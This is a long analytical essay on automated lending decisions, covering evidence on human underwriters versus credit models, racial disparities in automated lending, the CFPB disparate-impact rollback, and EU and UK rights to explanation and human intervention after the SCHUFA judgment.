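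In *When Models Fail*, a University of Kentucky working paper, Khoei (2025) tested whether underwriters coped better than software. She used data on American car loans that lenders had bundled into securities, which show whether a person or a system approved each loan. She couldn't compare the two groups of loans directly, because lenders approve the safest applicants automatically and pass doubtful ones to people. But the share of automated approvals jumped at certain credit scores at two lenders, at 720 for Nissan's finance arm and at 660 and 700 for Volkswagen's. A Nissan borrower with a score of 721 is hardly different from one with 719, but software was noticeably more likely to have approved the borrower with 721. Khoei compared defaults on either side of these scores, before and after the pandemic began.

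She found no significant difference for loans made before the pandemic. That fits the car-loan experiment, in which the software's advantage was smaller among borrowers with good scores. For loans made after the pandemic began, she estimates that automated approval raised the chance of default within three years by 14.3 percentage points.

That figure is hard to believe. Only 2.7% of the loans in this sample defaulted within three years, and about a third of the loans were automated. If automation had added 14 points to the default risk of all the automated loans, the overall rate would have been far higher than 2.7%. The estimate can apply only to borrowers who would have gone to an underwriter had they scored slightly lower, and there were few of them. During the pandemic, crossing a threshold raised the chance of automated approval by only about 5.6 points. Default rates on the two sides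 of the threshold differed by 0.8 points. Attributing that whole difference to those 5.6 borrowers in every hundred means dividing 0.8 by 0.056, which gives 14.3 points and magnifies any error in the 0.8 in the same proportion. The earlier finding of "no difference" was just as imprecise, since it is compatible with a default rate ten points higher or lower for automated loans.

After the pandemic began, loans approved by software were larger relative to the value of the car than those approved by underwriters, which suggests that underwriters had tightened their terms and the software had not. Khoei infers that underwriters discounted inflated credit scores and expected layoffs. This is plausible, but her data do not record their reasoning.

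She also compared whole lenders, using about 4.5 million loans. Defaults within a year rose by 1.2 percentage points at fully automated lenders, such as Capital One and Ford Credit, relative to lenders that also used underwriters, such as Toyota and Ally. The increase was largest among borrowers with low scores. This estimate is more believable, but the two groups had very different default rates before the pandemic, when 2.5% of loans at the mixed lenders defaulted within a year, against 0.4% at the automated ones. Khoei's averages imply that defaults then fell by roughly three-quarters overall, presumably in part because of government support. If defaults had fallen by the same proportion in both groups, the automated lenders would have appeared to do worse by about 1.6 points without any model failing. Khoei compared borrowers with similar scores and incomes, which should remove some of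 this effect, but perhaps not all.

So her paper is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size. The damage also seems to have been temporary. When she followed the Nissan and Volkswagen loans for a third year, the gap in defaults narrowed, which she attributes to lenders updating their models.

Online lenders to small businesses, which relied on data alone, faced the same shock. In *Models behaving badly*, Ben-David, Johnson and Stulz (2025) report that demand on one lending platform doubled in March 2020, but supply collapsed as most lenders cut back sharply or stopped lending. They argue that lending of this kind cannot cope with conditions very different from those in which the lenders calibrated their models. An earlier version of the paper emphasised the lenders' finances, because a shock that lowers the value of a lender's existing loans can leave it short of money for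 new ones. Both explanations may be true. Experienced loan officers might have kept some credit flowing if the models had become useless, but not if the lenders had run out of money.

The managers of these firms had some control because they could stop lending when they no longer trusted the results, but they had no other way to decide on loans. According to Khoei, even lenders with underwriters could shift only a small share of loans to them in 2020, because the existing staff were busy and new ones take a long time to train. A bank that dismisses its underwriters in good years therefore can't expect to replace them quickly in a crisis.

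### What a person can add to a model

The underwriters in the car-loan experiment had little chance to learn anything that wasn't also available to the software, because in most American car lending the dealer works with the customer and sends the lender an electronic form. People may do better where they have soft information, and Indarte gave small-business loans as an example.

Costello, Down and Mehta (2020), in *Machine plus man*, tested this with suppliers that in effect lend to business customers by letting them pay later. The suppliers subscribed to a service that used a neural network to score their customers and recommend a credit limit for each. In late 2018 the researchers gave a random half of 428 suppliers an on-screen slider that let them raise or lower the recommended limit to reflect what they knew. The other half saw the recommendation without the slider.

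Over the next three months, suppliers with the slider departed further from the model than those without it, and their customers' payment records and credit scores improved more. Costello and colleagues found that the improvement in credit risk came entirely from customers that were private firms with no published accounts and no social media presence. For other customers, the extra discretion made no detectable difference. Where suppliers were competing for a customer, it made credit risk worse, but they also won more sales, so some may have taken the risk on purpose.

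Even suppliers without the slider could often depart from the recommendation to some extent, so the experiment compared more discretion with less. Three months is also a short time to judge credit, and one of the researchers sat on the advisory board of the company that sold the scores. Still, the result fits Meehl's broken-leg example well, because people improved on the model when they knew a customer about whom it had little data. Some of the private information was rather weak, such as one supplier's note that a customer had promised to pay eventually because the supplier had been "cool enough to give us 45 day terms".

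Discretion worked less well at a lender in Zhejiang province, China. The company used loan officers until 2020 and then let software decide alone. In 2023 it hired new officers to make the final decision, mainly because regulators had capped interest rates and the model was now rejecting too many applicants. The officer reads the model's recommendation and talks to the applicant online for about half an hour. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) compares the profit on the loans that officers approved in 2024 with an estimate of what the company would have earned by following the model. On average the officers reduced profit by about 0.5% of the amount lent. They improved on the model in 52% of cases, but their mistakes lost more money than those improvements gained.

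Officers did better when their notes contained soft information, such as an explanation for a lawsuit or a promise of support from the applicant's family. They did worse when they had personal connections to the applicant, when they had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, and late on Fridays, when weekly targets were due. They also did worse in industries they didn't know and in the half hour before dinner. Signs of overload and fatigue explained more of the variation in their results than soft information and bad incentives combined.

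These are correlations from one company, and they cover only loans that officers approved. But in July 2024 the company began to count defaults explicitly when it assessed its officers, which is relevant to Indarte's question about the car underwriters. Afterwards, soft information helped more and most of the incentive problems shrank. Complexity and fatigue did more harm, perhaps because the officers now had more to think about, so better pay rules seem to solve only part of the problem.

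The way a lender presents the model's advice may also matter. In another field experiment, which Tian Lu of Arizona State University describes in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to question the AI's recommendations rather than accept them automatically. This is a reason to doubt that human review alone will do much good.

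In the electrician's case, this evidence supports letting a loan officer adjust her score for her hospital stay, but not letting him make the whole decision. The stay is relevant and the lender can check it, but the scorecard has no field for it. An officer who adjusts her score for it will probably improve the forecast, provided the lender gives him time to read the file and doesn't pay him per contract. There is much less reason to let him reconsider how much her rent, income and recent credit applications should count, because the scorecard already includes them and an equation usually combines them better than he can. He should have that wider freedom only when something like a pandemic has made the scorecard's evidence out of date, and only until the lender has new evidence to put into it.

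## Racial disparities in automated small-business and mortgage lending

A lender can become more accurate overall and still treat some groups worse. American lenders refuse Black applicants more often than white ones, and economists have long argued over how much of the gap comes from prejudice and how much from differences in credit risk. The Paycheck Protection Program made this question easier to answer because the government guaranteed every loan in full, so a bank had almost no reason to care whether a particular firm would repay. Congress created the program in March 2020 to help small firms pay their staff during the pandemic, and by the end of May 2021 private lenders had made 11.8 million loans worth about $800 billion. The government also set the interest rate at 1% and the size of each loan at two and a half times the firm's monthly payroll.

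Banks had to decide whom to serve first, and the government gave them no specific guidance on the order. Some received 100 or even 1,000 times their usual number of applications, and the first $349 billion ran out in 13 days.

Howell, Kuchler and colleagues (2024), in *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access*, studied who got these loans. Many borrowers had not stated their race, so the researchers estimated it from each owner's surname and the racial make-up of the neighbourhood. They then used a machine-learning model to refine the estimate with first names, the industry and whether the firm had employees. They trained the model on some of the borrowers who had stated their race and tested it on others. In the test group, 84% of the owners it labelled Black described themselves as Black. Some of its errors may have been useful, because a bank employee who saw only the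 name might have made the same ones. For example, the model labelled a Black owner called Rodriguez as Hispanic.

Online lenders, which had automated nearly the whole process, made 26.5% of their loans to Black-owned firms. The figure was 6.2% at the four largest banks and 3.3% at small banks, where staff did much more of the work by hand. This comparison proves little by itself, since online lenders differ from banks in many other ways.

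Twenty small and medium-sized banks provided a cleaner test because they automated partway through the programme. Some hired Biz2Credit, whose software checked the documents, screened for fraud and made the decision. The customer website stayed the same, so applicants had no new reason to choose these banks. Before automation, 4.4% of the banks' loans under the programme went to Black-owned firms. Automation raised that share by 6 percentage points relative to similar banks that had not automated. When Howell and colleagues compared loans of similar size to similar firms in the same areas, the increase was 4.3 points, enough to nearly double the original share.

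Fees are part of the explanation. A bank earned 5% on small loans, or about $740 on the median loan to a Black-owned firm and $1,190 on the median loan to a white-owned one. If both applications take an employee the same time, the bank tends to process the smaller loan later. Software removes most of that work and also makes it easier to lend where the bank has no branch.

But automation had a larger effect in areas with more racial animus, which the researchers measured in six ways, including racist Google searches, tests of implicit and explicit bias, and housing segregation. Processing costs do not explain that pattern well. Banks also had no financial reason to use race to predict default, which would have been illegal anyway, because they had nothing to lose from a default. Dislike of Black customers is therefore the most likely explanation.

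Applications from Lendio, an online marketplace that sent about 280,000 completed applications to different lenders more or less at random, support this reading. Black-owned firms were as likely as others to get the loan at online lenders, but 3.9 percentage points less likely at conventional lenders. They were 5.8 points more likely to end up with no loan from any lender under the programme when Lendio sent them to a conventional lender. The researchers found no sign that fraud, weaker finances or the lack of an existing bank relationship explained the overall pattern.

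One of the researchers worked for Ocrolus, which automates lenders' paperwork and supplied some of the data, and another was an unpaid contractor there. A more important limitation is that the software in this programme only had to process documents, not predict who would default, which is the difficult part of ordinary lending.

### Mortgages at online and conventional lenders

Researchers can make a similar comparison of mortgage prices. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies, buy home loans from American lenders and take on the credit risk. They charge for that risk on a fixed scale, based mainly on the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value. If two borrowers are at the same point on the scale, the lender has no credit-risk reason to charge one more than the other.

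Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022) found in *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* that lenders charged Black and Latino borrowers significantly higher interest than other borrowers of equivalent risk, especially in neighbourhoods with many minority residents. The same was true of loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration, which serves many buyers with small deposits. The extra interest cost minority borrowers more than $450 million a year.

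The racial gap on loans sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac was about the same at online lenders as at conventional ones. Online lenders had smaller gaps on Federal Housing Administration (FHA) loans made between 2009 and 2015, and on FHA refinancing loans made in 2018 and 2019. So automation sometimes helped, but much less consistently than in the Paycheck Protection Program. One possible reason is that software can identify customers who are unlikely to compare offers and charge them more. If Black borrowers compare fewer offers because they have fewer lenders nearby, this pricing will produce a racial gap even if no one at the lender is prejudiced against them.

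The size of the gap is less certain than its existence. In their 2019 working paper, Bartlett and colleagues put the annual cost at $765 million, well above the figure they later published. They estimated that minority borrowers paid an extra 0.079 percentage points in interest on loans to buy a home, or about $240 a year on a $300,000 mortgage.

*How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2025) examined mortgage refusals using confidential application data, including the recommendations of automated underwriting systems that do not take race into account. These systems recommended approving minority applicants less often, because such applicants tended to have lower credit scores and more debt relative to the value of the home. Observed risk factors explained most of the racial gap in lenders' refusals, and other risk factors explained at least part of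 the remaining one to two percentage points. If this is right, replacing every biased loan officer would close only a small part of the gap, because most of it comes from differences in credit scores and debt, which may in turn reflect unequal wealth and past discrimination.

### Why a better model can widen the gap

Replacing a race-blind lending formula with a better one may not narrow the racial gap. *Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) compared traditional statistical models with machine learning for predicting defaults on American mortgages. Black and Hispanic borrowers were disproportionately less likely to gain from the switch to machine learning. Fuster and colleagues expected approvals to rise in every group, but they also expected average prices to rise for Black and Hispanic borrowers. These results come from a simulated market, so they do not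 show what happened at lenders that changed models.

Fuster and colleagues distinguish two ways a better model can have unequal effects. The first is flexibility, the ability to find more complicated links between an applicant's finances and default. This can have unequal effects even if the model has no data on race. As an invented example, suppose 100 Black and 100 white applicants have the same credit score, and a simple model predicts that 6% of them will default. A flexible model finds that an irregular income raises the risk of default when combined with a small deposit, and it divides the 200 applicants into two equal groups with default risks of 3% and 9%.

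| | Risk of 3% | Risk of 9% | Average risk, simple model | Average risk, flexible model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White applicants | 60 | 40 | 6% | 5.4% |
| Black applicants | 40 | 60 | 6% | 6.6% |

If the lender charges riskier applicants more, Black applicants now pay more on average than white ones, even though every prediction is accurate. Going back to the simple model would remove this gap but overcharge the 40 Black applicants whose real risk is 3%.

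The second way, which the researchers call triangulation, is for a model to combine permitted facts to infer a forbidden one. A lender may delete race from its data, but an applicant's address, college and first name together can reveal it fairly well. A fact that stands in for a protected trait is called a proxy. The law professors Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz, in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (2020), define proxy discrimination as the use of a neutral-looking trait whose value to the user comes at least partly from its link with a protected group. They warn that software will search for such traits whenever group membership helps predict the outcome, even if its designers don't want it to.

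A lender can check for proxies by testing whether a variable still predicts default among people of the same race. If it does not, the variable was useful only because it sorted applicants by race, and there is little reason to keep it. If it does, the variable carries real information about the applicants, though using it may still widen the gap. In the published paper, Fuster and his colleagues attribute the increase in disparity mainly to flexibility, so a ban on proxies would leave most of the increase in place.

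Automation can thus reduce one kind of unfairness and increase another at the same bank. Suppose an officer who used the simple model had refused ten of the 100 Black applicants because he disliked them. The flexible model approves all 100, so ten people get loans they should have had before. The 40 safer applicants also pay less than they would have under the simple model, and the other 60 pay more. Whether the bank has become fairer depends on how we weigh a refusal out of prejudice against a higher price based on an accurate forecast. I doubt many people would want the officer back, but the 60 might still reasonably object if their irregular incomes came from discrimination at work.

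### Ten lenders and one model

Unfairness can also arise from the way lenders' mistakes combine. Suppose ten lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of good applicants. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten refuse a given good applicant is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If all ten use the same model, they make the same mistakes, and one good applicant in ten cannot get a loan from any of them.

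If 1,000 good applicants each try all ten lenders, the lenders will wrongly refuse about 1,000 applications whether they decide independently or share a model. When they decide independently, roughly 65% of applicants are refused at least once, but practically everyone gets a loan. When they share a model, all ten lenders refuse the same 100 applicants and approve the other 900. This concentration of bad outcomes on the same people is called outcome homogenisation.

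Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022) that a single arbitrary refusal does not usually wrong the applicant. They think a person is wronged when the same algorithm or several algorithms built on the same data shut them out of a wide range of opportunities for no good reason. They propose adding some randomness to the decisions so that the same people do not lose every time.

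Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, in *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), measured the problem by comparing how often every system fails the same person with how often this would happen if the errors were independent. In the example of the ten lenders, the first figure is a billion times the second. On data sets commonly used in fairness research, models trained on the same data reliably produced more homogeneous outcomes, and the effect was generally larger for individuals than for groups. Results were mixed when systems shared a general-purpose base model instead of training data. The finding on shared data matters for credit because lenders that build their own models still get much of their information from the same few credit bureaus.

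Loan officers' errors are also correlated. If most bankers in a town distrust Black business owners, an owner rejected by one bank will probably meet the same distrust at the next. Something like this may have happened to the Lendio applicants who got no loan at all. An automated lender that does not share the local prejudice reduces homogenisation, as long as the other lenders don't all adopt the same software. Many American mortgage lenders already use the same automated underwriting systems, those of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

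Variety also helps bad applicants get loans. If ten independent lenders each wrongly approve 10% of bad applicants, about 65% of bad applicants will find someone to lend to them, and other borrowers will pay for the defaults. But lenders would not need ten different models to get most of the benefit of variety. With two independent models, one good applicant in 100 would be rejected by every lender, and with three, one in 1,000. These figures assume that applicants keep trying, which the electrician might be reluctant to do, since recent credit applications had already lowered her score.

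### The Earnest settlement

In July 2025 Massachusetts settled a case against Earnest Operations, a student loan company. Earnest had used a three-stage algorithmic process for personal and student loans since 2014 (ABA Banking Journal, *Mass. AG reaches settlement with student loan firm for $2.5M*, 2025). One of its models used the "Cohort Default Rate", the average default rate among borrowers from the applicant's college (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). The state alleged that this variable penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones, in both approvals and loan terms. The test of Upstart with applicants from three different colleges raised the same concern.

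The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office also alleged that Earnest had never tested its models for unequal effects, had automatically refused some applicants because of their immigration status, and had sent people inaccurate reasons for refusals. It accused the company's staff of making arbitrary assessments and said that Earnest had trained its models on such decisions, the kind of human judgement that automation is supposed to replace.

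Under the settlement, Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million, stop using the college variable and the immigration rule, adopt written policies on AI and report regularly to the state. It denied the allegations, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr's *Massachusetts AG Reaches Settlement With Student Loan Company, Earnest Operations LLC* (2025), and no court ruled on them.

### The fight over disparate impact

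The state's complaint about the college variable is a typical claim of disparate impact, which does not require proof that the lender meant to discriminate. Regulation B allowed such claims under the "effects test" until the CFPB removed that test. The agency proposed the change in November 2025, received about 64,500 comments and adopted it unchanged.

The legal argument is about the wording of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bans discrimination "on the basis of" race and other traits and does not mention effects. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) points out that the Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims under employment and housing laws only after examining each law's wording. Supporters of the old disparate-impact test can cite a 1976 Senate report that said courts and agencies could look at the effects of a lender's practices as well as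 its motives. The Federal Reserve relied on that history when it wrote the test into Regulation B.

The new rule is still in force. Fair-housing groups and two companies sued in Washington in May, but they did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, according to Consumer Finance Monitor. The two sides will not finish their written arguments until 12 January 2027, and the loser will probably appeal. In November the CFPB asked the judge to uphold the rule and argued that its opponents mostly just disagreed with the policy, as Perera reported in *CFPB Says Anti-Bias Rule Rollback Tracks Fair Lending Law* (2026). In the October lawsuit, in Massachusetts, the plaintiffs also claim that the CFPB's acting director had no authority to issue the rule, according to Legal 500's *Fair Lending Groups Challenge CFPB’s Regulation B Amendments* (2026).

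Even if the challengers win, borrowers may get no compensation for harm they suffer before the ruling. The Act protects lenders that follow an official CFPB rule in good faith, and National Law Review's *ECOA's Safe Harbor* argues that this protection should still apply if a court strikes down the rule.

The Supreme Court's 2015 decision on the Fair Housing Act still allows disparate-impact claims about mortgages, but not about ordinary loans to small firms. The Earnest settlement, set out in the *Assurance of Discontinuance* from the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, is based on state consumer protection law, so Massachusetts should be able to bring similar cases. A borrower's protection against an unintentionally biased model now depends more on the type of loan and the state she lives in.

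### Can anyone audit the lender?

Defenders of automated lending have a good reply to much of this, which is that an auditor can examine a model but not a loan officer's mind. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues develop the argument in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018). An auditor can give a model the same application thousands of times, changing one fact each time, and see how the result changes. A loan officer may not know why he refused someone, and if he does, he may lie.

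The contrast is real but overstated, because auditors can test officers' decisions without knowing their motives. The Lendio comparison did this, but it needed a huge number of applications and a marketplace that happened to distribute them almost at random. It revealed a pattern across many lenders without identifying any biased employee. Most officers handle too few applications for anyone to tell prejudice from chance. A bank that finds bias in a model can also correct it for every later applicant, whereas retraining an officer may achieve nothing. Having that officer review the model's decisions could also reintroduce his biases.

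The advantage exists only if somebody carries out the audit. Earnest allegedly did not test its models at all, and a lender that faces no liability for unequal effects has less reason to look for them. National Mortgage News' *CFPB sued over new rule that would weaken fair-lending laws* notes that the rule affects the firms that lenders hire to check their compliance with fair-lending law. Two of these firms, BLDS and SolasAI, are among those suing the CFPB. They have a commercial interest in the case, but the fact that they expect to lose work if lenders no longer have to worry about disparate impact also suggests that lenders would do less checking.

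An auditor also needs to know the applicants' race. American lenders must collect it for most mortgages but generally may not ask for it on other consumer loans. For those loans, the auditor has to estimate race from names and addresses, much as Howell and her colleagues did, and errors in the estimates can make a racial gap look smaller or larger than it is.

Even with perfect data, an audit of one lender cannot detect outcome homogenisation. Each of the ten lenders in the example wrongly refuses 10% of good applicants whether or not they share a model, so ten separate audits would give the same results either way. Finding the people whom every lender refuses would require following the same applicants from one lender to the next, which a regulator or credit bureau might be able to do but a single bank could not.

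## The SCHUFA judgment and the right to human intervention

An audit can reveal that a lender treats a group badly, but it does little for an individual applicant who has been refused credit. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

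Although the article is worded as a right, it works as a ban, which a company can breach even if nobody complains. The Court of Justice of the EU confirmed this reading in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), described below. A company may automate a significant decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards, or the person explicitly consents. In each case the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

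The meaning of "necessary" matters because a bank could nearly always pay someone to read the file. Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, automation is not necessary if the company has an effective and less intrusive alternative, but a very large number of applications can make it necessary.

Even under an exception, an automated decision may rely on sensitive data, such as health data, only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest. This complicates one obvious remedy for the electrician with the hospital stay, which is to add a question about illness to the form and feed the answer into the scorecard. A bank under EU law would normally need her explicit consent to do that.

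### A refused loan in Germany

SCHUFA is a private company that collects data on German consumers and sells credit scores to banks and other businesses. A lender refused a loan to a woman the court papers call OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held and to erase some entries she said were wrong.

SCHUFA described its method to her in broad terms and disclosed her score, which was 85.96% according to Nathan Genicot in Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). If the score is read literally as a chance of repayment, SCHUFA expected about one in seven people like her to default. It would not say which facts it had used or how much each one counted, because it regarded these as trade secrets. It added that it only sent information to its business partners, and that they made the decisions.

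OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse in October 2018. The commissioner rejected her complaint in June 2020, and she appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court saw that SCHUFA's defence could leave OQ without the explanation that the GDPR requires for automated decisions. If only the bank had made a decision, SCHUFA did not owe her an explanation. The bank might owe her one, but could not give it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The Wiesbaden court asked the Court of Justice whether producing the score could itself count as the decision.

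On 7 December 2023 the Court of Justice held that an agency that produces a credit score can itself be making an automated decision under Article 22, if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. Article 22 applies when there is a decision, when it rests solely on automated processing, and when it affects the person significantly. The Court held that "decision" was broad enough to include calculating a score, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's process was automatic. It found the effect significant because, according to the Wiesbaden court, banks refuse the loan in almost all cases where the score is too low. The Court warned that a narrower reading would let companies get around Article 22 by splitting the work between them.

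Although a score is technically only a prediction, the Court considered its effect on the applicant. If a low score nearly always leads to a refusal, the outcome of her application depends on the agency's calculation.

After the judgment, SCHUFA could still produce credit scores, but it needed one of the three exceptions. The Wiesbaden court thought only one national law might provide one. This was section 31 of Germany's data protection act, which allows the use of a score if, among other things, it rests on a recognised statistical method and not on address data alone. The court had serious doubts about this law because it regulates how businesses use scores, not how agencies produce them. The Court of Justice left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether the law qualified.

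Genicot welcomes the result but points out that the same score can be a decision when one bank follows it automatically and only information when another bank weighs it against other facts. An agency must tell people about automated decisions before it processes their data, but at that point it may not know who will use the score or how. He suggests treating every credit agency score as a decision. He also points to American law, which requires agencies to disclose scores and the main factors that lowered them, however the scores are later used.

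### The employee who signs

Suppose a bank employs someone to sign every refusal. The judgment does not discuss this case, but its reasoning suggests that her signature makes little legal difference to the agency, because the test is how strongly the bank relies on the score. If she follows the score in almost every case, the agency has in effect made the decision before she opens the file, and Article 22 applies to the agency.

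The bank may also have made an automated decision, even if an employee approved it. The 2018 guidelines say that a company cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. An employee who only clicks "confirm" two hundred times a day does not meet this standard, even if her contract gives her the final decision.

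The judgment is less helpful if the bank built the score itself. Much of the Court's argument concerned the problem that one company could explain the score while another had made the decision, and this problem doesn't arise when a single bank does both. A court would have to rely more on the general purpose of Article 22 and on evidence of what the employee does in practice.

That evidence is hard to interpret because an officer who studies every file and agrees with a good model 98% of the time produces the same figures as one who agrees 98% of the time without reading anything. A bank could also tell its staff to overturn a few refusals each week to make their involvement look real. A regulator would learn more from how long the officer spends on a file, what she can see besides the score, and what happens to her if she disagrees with it.

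### What the applicant may ask to know

The right to contest a decision is hard to use without knowing the reasons for it. The GDPR's binding articles require "meaningful information about the logic involved", but the word "explanation" appears only in the preamble, so lawyers argued for years about whether people had a right to an explanation.

The Court of Justice largely settled the matter on 27 February 2025, in a case against Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment found her insufficiently creditworthy. The Court held that she could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a complicated formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough. It might be enough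 to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

From an explanation of this kind, the electrician would learn that she scored 580 on the invented scorecard, that the bank required 600, and that she would have scored 620 without the two missed payments. This is more useful than the American list of "principal reasons" because it shows her how much the payments mattered. If they were someone else's, she would also know that correcting her record would get her the loan. But like the American list, it does not explain why missed payments should count so heavily when the borrower was in hospital.

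Dun & Bradstreet had claimed trade secrecy, as SCHUFA had. The Court ruled that an agency cannot simply withhold the information on that ground. The agency must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the applicant's interest against the agency's.

Hamburg's data protection commissioner fined a financial company €492,000 in 2025 over decisions of this kind. The company's software had refused credit cards to several customers with good credit, and the company had not given them adequate reasons when they asked. The fine was for the failure to explain, so the case offers little guidance on whether the company was allowed to automate the refusals.

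SCHUFA introduced a simpler score in 2026. It runs from 100 to 999 points and uses 12 criteria, including the age of a person's oldest credit card and the time she has lived at her current address. Consumers can see how many points they received for each criterion, which is roughly the information OQ had requested without success. A borrower who has just moved for a better job can now see that the move lowered her score, but knowing this does not restore the lost points.

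### The dispute over Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to loosen Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. The proposal would count an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, warned that automation could then become the default in areas such as credit, with human intervention "reduced to a formal rather than meaningful safeguard". Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy officer at the network, told Vorniceanu (2026), in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance*, that if necessity depends on how a company has designed its service, the company can make automation necessary by building its business around it.

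The Commission's version would help lenders that offer instant online loans, which can't easily tell under the stricter reading whether they are acting lawfully. It would also help their customers, many of whom want an answer in seconds. Customers would keep the right to ask for human intervention afterwards, but they would rely on it for most of the protection the ban now gives them, so how much they lose depends on how well that right works.

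Member states resisted the Commission's change. *Datenschutz-Reform*, an article by the German news site Netzpolitik, reports that the change was removed in the February first draft of a common position in the Council, where national governments negotiate EU laws. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reached the same conclusion. The Council agreed its final negotiating position on 21 October 2026. *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*, a summary by the Society for Computers & Law, covers changes on pseudonymised data, scientific research, AI development and the reporting of data breaches, but mentions none on automated decisions. That is consistent with the February draft, but it is weak evidence because a summary can leave out parts of a long legal text.

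The law has not changed yet. Rudl reported in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) that the European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027. The two sides can negotiate only after that, and until they agree, the SCHUFA judgment applies to the existing Article 22.

### The AI Act and the British alternative

The EU's AI Act classes AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect fraud. It also covers systems that assess risk and set prices for individuals in life and health insurance, but not in car or home insurance. Suppliers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep documentation and design the system so that people can oversee it. A bank or insurer that uses one must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must also assess the effects on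 fundamental rights before first using the system.

The Act also gives a person the right to ask for an explanation of the part that a high-risk system played in a decision that significantly harmed her, and of the main elements of the decision. This right applies even if the decision was not *solely* automated, so a bank could not avoid it by having an employee sign off. But the Act does not cover a system that only follows rules written entirely by people. A rule that refuses everyone with two missed payments can therefore fall under Article 22 but outside the AI Act.

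Lenders now have until December 2027, rather than August 2026, to meet the main duties for these systems. The AI part of the Omnibus, which moved the deadline, was adopted on 29 June 2026, according to the Society for Computers & Law. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Daten-Omnibus* that the new deadlines took effect in July.

Britain has gone further than the Commission proposed to. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the general ban inherited from the GDPR with a general permission. A company may now make most significant decisions by software alone, provided it tells people about them and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tight limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement", so an employee who only clicks to approve the software's decision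 again does not count.

The electrician, who asked a British bank for her £12,000, therefore can't object merely because software refused her, but she can object if nobody will listen to her afterwards. A German applicant can object on both grounds for now, but if the bank successfully relies on one of the exceptions, she is in much the same position as the electrician.

### Why have these rights?

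Legislators have explained what these rights are more clearly than why people should have them. In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh defends a right to explanation on the basis of what she calls informed self-advocacy. She argues that people need to understand the institutions that have power over them so that they can pursue their own goals and protect themselves from mistakes. With an explanation, the electrician can learn what to change before she applies again. She can also notice if the bank has used a wrong fact and demand a correction.

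Vredenburgh's argument fits credit well, because most people cannot simply do without banks. It gives applicants a serious claim to an explanation. But an explanation may help some applicants manipulate the score, and a lender may give up a more accurate model because it can't explain the model's decisions. Some people whom that model would have approved are then refused credit. We would still need to know how much accuracy a lender has to sacrifice before deciding how far the claim extends.

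In *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist* (2022), Tae Wan Kim and Bryan Routledge argue that a customer who gives a company her data consents only incompletely, because neither she nor the company can foresee everything an algorithm will later do with it. She therefore has to trust the company to act acceptably in situations they never discussed. They conclude that, as part of that trust, the company owes her explanations after the event.

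Their argument works better against a bank than against a credit agency. The electrician chose her bank and filled in its form. SCHUFA, as Genicot notes, has no contract with the consumers it scores and gets their data from other companies. OQ could hardly have trusted a company she had not dealt with. Yet she seems to have had at least as good a claim to an explanation as a bank's own customer, which suggests that the agency's power over her matters more than any trust between them.

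An explanation has little value if the applicant cannot act on it. In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban, two American law professors, argue for a separate right to challenge machine decisions. They compare it with due process, the legal principle that someone facing a serious loss should get a fair chance to respond. A challenge can correct a mistake in one case, and many similar challenges may alert the lender to a fault in the model.

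These arguments support explaining decisions to people and letting them challenge the result, but none shows that a person must make the original decision. A lender could let software refuse the electrician, explain the refusal clearly and give her a good way to appeal.

### Huq's alternative

Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, doubts that people should have a general right to a human decision. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), which is mainly about government decisions, he considers four possible justifications: human decisions might be more accurate overall, they might give people a better chance to take part and to hear reasons, they might be better reasoned or more attentive to the individual, or machine decisions might harm others. He concludes that none of these justifies a general right, partly because human officials often fail by the same standards.

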